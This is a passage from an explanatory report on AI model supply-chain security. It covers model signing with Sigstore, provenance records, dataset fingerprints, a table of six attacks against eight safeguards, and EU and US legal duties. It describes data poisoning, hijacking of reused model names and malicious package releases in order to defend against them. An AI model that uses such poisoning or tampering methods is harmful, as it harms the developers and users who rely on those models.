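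The researchers then tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed their inputs. They couldn't reproduce any of the common 4-bit files from the published information alone. When they added a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the network, they reproduced seven of eight files on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on ARM processors. Changing the compiler setting can also make every tested machine produce the same file. This change increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, by only 0.06%.

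### How a publisher signs a model

A digital signature lets a customer check that a file came from a particular publisher and hasn't changed since. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, adapted Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, to models. The publisher's side has six steps:

1. A program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest.
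2. The program creates a new pair of keys, one secret and one public.
3. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to that account and typically expires after ten minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest with the secret key, which it then no longer needs.
5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones, and returns a proof that the entry exists.
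6. The publisher uploads the manifest, signature, certificate and proof together with the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the format packs them into one file.

The customer's program hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. It checks the signature against the certificate and the proof against the log. It must also check that the certificate names the right publisher, since anyone can sign a model with their own account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows a verification command that requires the customer to state the expected account and login service.

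Sigstore's public log follows the design of Certificate Transparency, a system of logs for website certificates that began after a 2011 break-in at the certificate company DigiNotar. Customers can use the log to check that everyone else is getting the same version of the model. Publishers can use it to find signatures they didn't make, but only if they check it. As with website certificates, being listed in the log doesn't mean a model is trustworthy.

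Signing helps most when someone replaces a model after its release. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2023 search that found 1,681 exposed Hugging Face tokens. A thief with one of them could upload an altered model, but would also need the owner's login to sign it.

Hashing is the slowest part of signing a model. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, hashing and signing took 1.4 seconds for a 14-gigabyte model and about 32 minutes for the 2,276-gigabyte Llama 3.1 405B. The signing itself took less than a second in each case. Customers also have to hash the files, but the remaining checks take about six milliseconds.

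### Signing on the main hubs

In June 2025, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues introduced a common format for signing models in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, is an industry group. The *model-signing 1.1.1* software lets a company sign with traditional keys or certificates instead of Sigstore's login.

NVIDIA signs every version of its own models in its NGC catalogue in this format. OpenSSF also names Kaggle as a hub that has integrated the format, but describes a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Hugging Face has an older system in which publishers manage their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found signatures on fewer than 2% of the models hosted there.

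Signatures are of little use to customers unless a program checks them. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still have to set up this check themselves for when a server downloads a model. One add-on for Kubernetes can verify a model before the server starts, but only for jobs that the operator has labelled.

### What a valid signature doesn't show

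The malicious LiteLLM release in October had a valid signature, and the Ultralytics attack in 2024 was similar. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that the first malicious Ultralytics releases carried valid attestations (signed statements about where a file came from) because the project's own workflow had published them. The attackers uploaded the later releases with an old token, and these had no attestations. This difference let investigators tell the two groups apart, but anyone who relied on attestations would have accepted the first group.

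A signature also covers only the files the publisher includes. Arif and colleagues say that publishers on open hubs rarely sign the kinds of file their wrapper attack uses, because they treat templates and configuration files as freely editable.

Legitimate changes to a model also need a new signature. Google (2025) notes that different teams or companies usually handle a model's original training, its fine-tuning and its use in an application. After fine-tuning, the weights no longer match the first developer's signature, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that somebody has to measure and sign them again. If the kitchenware firm fine-tunes DistilBERT after verifying it, the firm has to sign the resulting classifier itself.

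### Provenance records and inventories

A provenance record describes how a file was made in more detail than a signature does. Under SLSA, a widely used framework for these records, a record lists the system that built the file, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of the file's dependencies (*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, 2026). PyPI's attestations usually contain less. In Nesbitt's example, the record identifies the workflow that uploaded a package but doesn't describe how the package was built.

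Datasets need records as well. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that a model's trainer publish a short fingerprint of the whole training set. The trainer hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains, which is the fingerprint. The trainer can later prove that a particular document was in the set by supplying the few hashes that connect it to the fingerprint, roughly 27 for a set of 100 million entries. A version of the method can also prove that a document was absent, without revealing the rest of the data.

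Computing the fingerprint for 100 million entries took 96 seconds. If researchers discovered a poisoned page, the kitchenware firm could ask DistilBERT's developer for proof that the page wasn't in the training data. But the fingerprint doesn't show that the developer used the data it describes. The firm would need either a proof of training, which takes a lot of computation, or special hardware to verify that.

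A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists everything in a finished software product, and an AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets. Neither prevents an attack, but when a component turns out to be malicious, a firm can use them to quickly find every program that contains it.

Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that companies rarely record how they change models after downloading them. Cisco's toolkit compares two models' configurations and, if necessary, their weights, to determine whether they have a common origin. It can expose a publisher's false claim to have trained a model from scratch, but it can't show that either model is safe.

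### Six attacks and eight safeguards

The table assumes that software enforces each check before using a file. It covers the attacks as they happened, although attackers might have adapted to a safeguard. "Stop" means preventing the main harm, and "limit" means reducing it or making it easier to find.

| Safeguard | Wiz's 2024 test | torchtriton | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Reused model names | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Split-view poisoning |
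|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned hash | No effect | Stop | Stop | Stop | No effect | Stop |
| One-week wait | No effect | Stop | Stop | Limit | No effect | No effect |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | No effect | No effect | Stop | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Reproducible build | No effect | Stop | Stop | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Signature | No effect | Stop | Limit | Limit | No effect | No effect |
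| Provenance record | No effect | Stop | Stop | Limit | No effect | No effect |
| Inventory | No effect | Limit | Limit | Limit | No effect | Limit |
| Isolation | Stop | Limit | Limit | Limit | Limit | No effect |

Pinning a hash would have stopped four of the six attacks. In the other two, the attackers uploaded their own files to a platform that processes files from strangers. Signatures and provenance records would not have stopped Wiz's researchers, who could have signed their hostile model and truthfully described how they made it. Isolation works against this kind of attack because it doesn't depend on who made the file. If Hugging Face had blocked containers from reaching the metadata service and required a login for the registry, the researchers could not have got beyond their own job. Isolation would have helped less in the July attack, because the dataset workers needed some credentials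 and the AI agents could read them.

The fake torchtriton would have failed any comparison with the real package's hash, source code, signature or provenance. Waiting a week before installing a new release would also have worked, since PyTorch's warning covered only six days of installations. Pinning would have protected only people who had already recorded the real package's hash, and most people who install nightly versions want the newest one. Short-lived credentials would not have helped, because whoever uploaded the fake used their own account. Isolation would have given the program access to fewer files and keys, but the program sent out the stolen data disguised as internet address look-ups, which many networks allow.

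The attackers took over Trivy five days before they published the malicious LiteLLM, so a short-lived credential stolen from the pipeline would probably have expired. A provenance check would have rejected the upload because it didn't come from the project's workflow. A signature is less certain to help. Nesbitt notes that if the package index signs every upload, a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. If the developers had kept a signing key in the pipeline, the attackers could have stolen that too. Isolation could have restricted where the malware sent data, but it couldn't have withheld the provider keys from a LiteLLM proxy, which needs them to work.

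When a stranger takes over an abandoned model name, pinning the exact revision blocks the new files, but requiring a signature may not. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs could confirm the identity of publishers who sign models, but if that identity is just an account name, the new owner could sign under it. A provenance record that relies on the account name would have the same weakness. The JavaScript index npm had a related problem because it linked publishing rights to a repository's name instead of its permanent ID. Waiting gives people time to notice the change, but there might be nobody checking. Rebuilding isn't an option for trained weights. An inventory would show which programs still use the old name, and isolation would restrict what the stranger's model could reach, as it did on Vertex AI.

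In split-view poisoning, the firm can reject replaced images by checking their hashes, if the maintainer computed those hashes from the original images. A signature on the list of links doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't change the list. Waiting to download the images can make the problem worse, because more domains expire. If the firm records where and when it downloaded each image, it can later remove images that came from a domain that changed hands. Isolation has no effect because the attack doesn't run code.

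For torchtriton and LiteLLM, an inventory would mainly help after the attack, by showing which machines had the package and which keys to replace.

### What developers report and fix

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, studied the problems that developers of AI projects discuss. In 2025 they collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects. They trained a classifier to recognise those about security, and it selected 312,868. In a sample they read, about 13% of the selected discussions were not about security, so the number that were is probably closer to 270,000. Only 320 of the discussions were linked to a CVE.

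The researchers then sorted 753 relevant posts into 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. One post could contain several of each.

| Area | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| Outside tools and packages | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

For outside packages, developers discussed nearly as many solutions as problems. They usually upgraded, removed or replaced the vulnerable package, and some added hash or signature checks to their installation scripts. For models, they mostly rewrote prompts or filtered outputs. The few solutions for data concerned privacy, such as removing names, and did not protect against poisoned examples. One img2dataset user reported that a dataset contained many malicious links.

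The size of the gap between software and data is uncertain. Incompatibility between files or programs was the largest group of problems, with 325 mentions. The researchers counted a resulting crash as a security problem because it makes a service unavailable, but many engineers would call it an ordinary bug. The sample also came about equally from both sites, although GitHub supplied about 97% of the selected posts.

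Even so, the shortage of solutions for models and data is probably real. An engineer can fix a bad package by installing a better version, but there is usually no corrected version of a poisoned dataset. Nguyen and colleagues want AI bills of materials to list a model's known weaknesses, where its data came from and how people processed it, which would at least warn the next user.

### What the hub, the platform and the customer can each do

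Only the hub can stop strangers from registering abandoned names or automatically sign models when publishers upload them. The platform has to isolate customers' jobs and keep its images up to date. It is also in the best position to check signatures, since it downloads the model onto the machine that will run it. The customer decides which publishers to trust, which versions to pin and which keys each job receives.

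Hubs and platforms can also decide whether a safeguard is on by default, and there is good evidence that people ignore optional ones. The low use of signing on Hugging Face is one example. RubyGems, the package index for the Ruby language, has a signing system, but people rarely use it, according to its guide, and the installer checks signatures only on request. When Safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, its maintainers said they wanted a safe format "everywhere by default" (PyTorch Foundation, 2026).

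A strict default can block legitimate work. PyTorch's weights-only mode rejects some legitimate models that people already use, and a strict hash check would discard most of the images in CC-3M. If a safeguard blocks too much, developers may turn it off for everyone, as flair's developers did.

As a compromise, one developer proposed that the Transformers library load pickle files only if the user explicitly allows it. Old models would still work, but users would have to choose to take the risk. Hubs could be stricter with new uploads than with old ones, because the publisher of a new model is usually still available to convert it to a safe format.

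Meiklejohn and colleagues also discuss the view that it is too early to require signing while tools change so quickly. They suggest starting with the hubs, so that developers don't have to build signing into every framework. This seems sensible, since a hub can sign models during upload without requiring publishers to learn a new tool.

### Legal duties

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places most of its duties on manufacturers of software and hardware products. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence on third-party components, including open-source ones, and keep an inventory of at least each product's direct dependencies. Under the act as adopted in 2024, they must report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026 and meet the other main duties from 11 December 2027. OpenSSF (2026) promotes its Gemara project as a way to meet the due-diligence requirements.

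Merely hosting other people's open-source files doesn't make a hub a manufacturer under this act. The act covers a cloud service mainly when a product needs it to work and the product's manufacturer is responsible for the service. The kitchenware firm would probably have no duties under the act for a classifier it uses only on its own website, but it might if it sold the classifier as a program.

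The EU AI Act has different rules for models and for the systems built with them. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. For high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or credit scoring, the act requires a risk assessment and documentation of training data and methods, according to Help Net Security. The act also requires these systems to have protection, where appropriate, against poisoned data and tampered pre-trained components.

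The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even then, a program that sorts kitchenware reviews would almost certainly not count as high-risk.

The main US guidance is voluntary. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework treats third-party components as a risk that an organisation's management should oversee. *Managing Supply Chain Risk to Machine Learning*, from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), gives more specific advice on data. It recommends finding out where inherited data came from, how it was collected and changed, and whether an attacker could have reached it along the way. The kitchenware firm could do this for SST-2, but for DistilBERT's training data it would have to rely on what the developer discloses.
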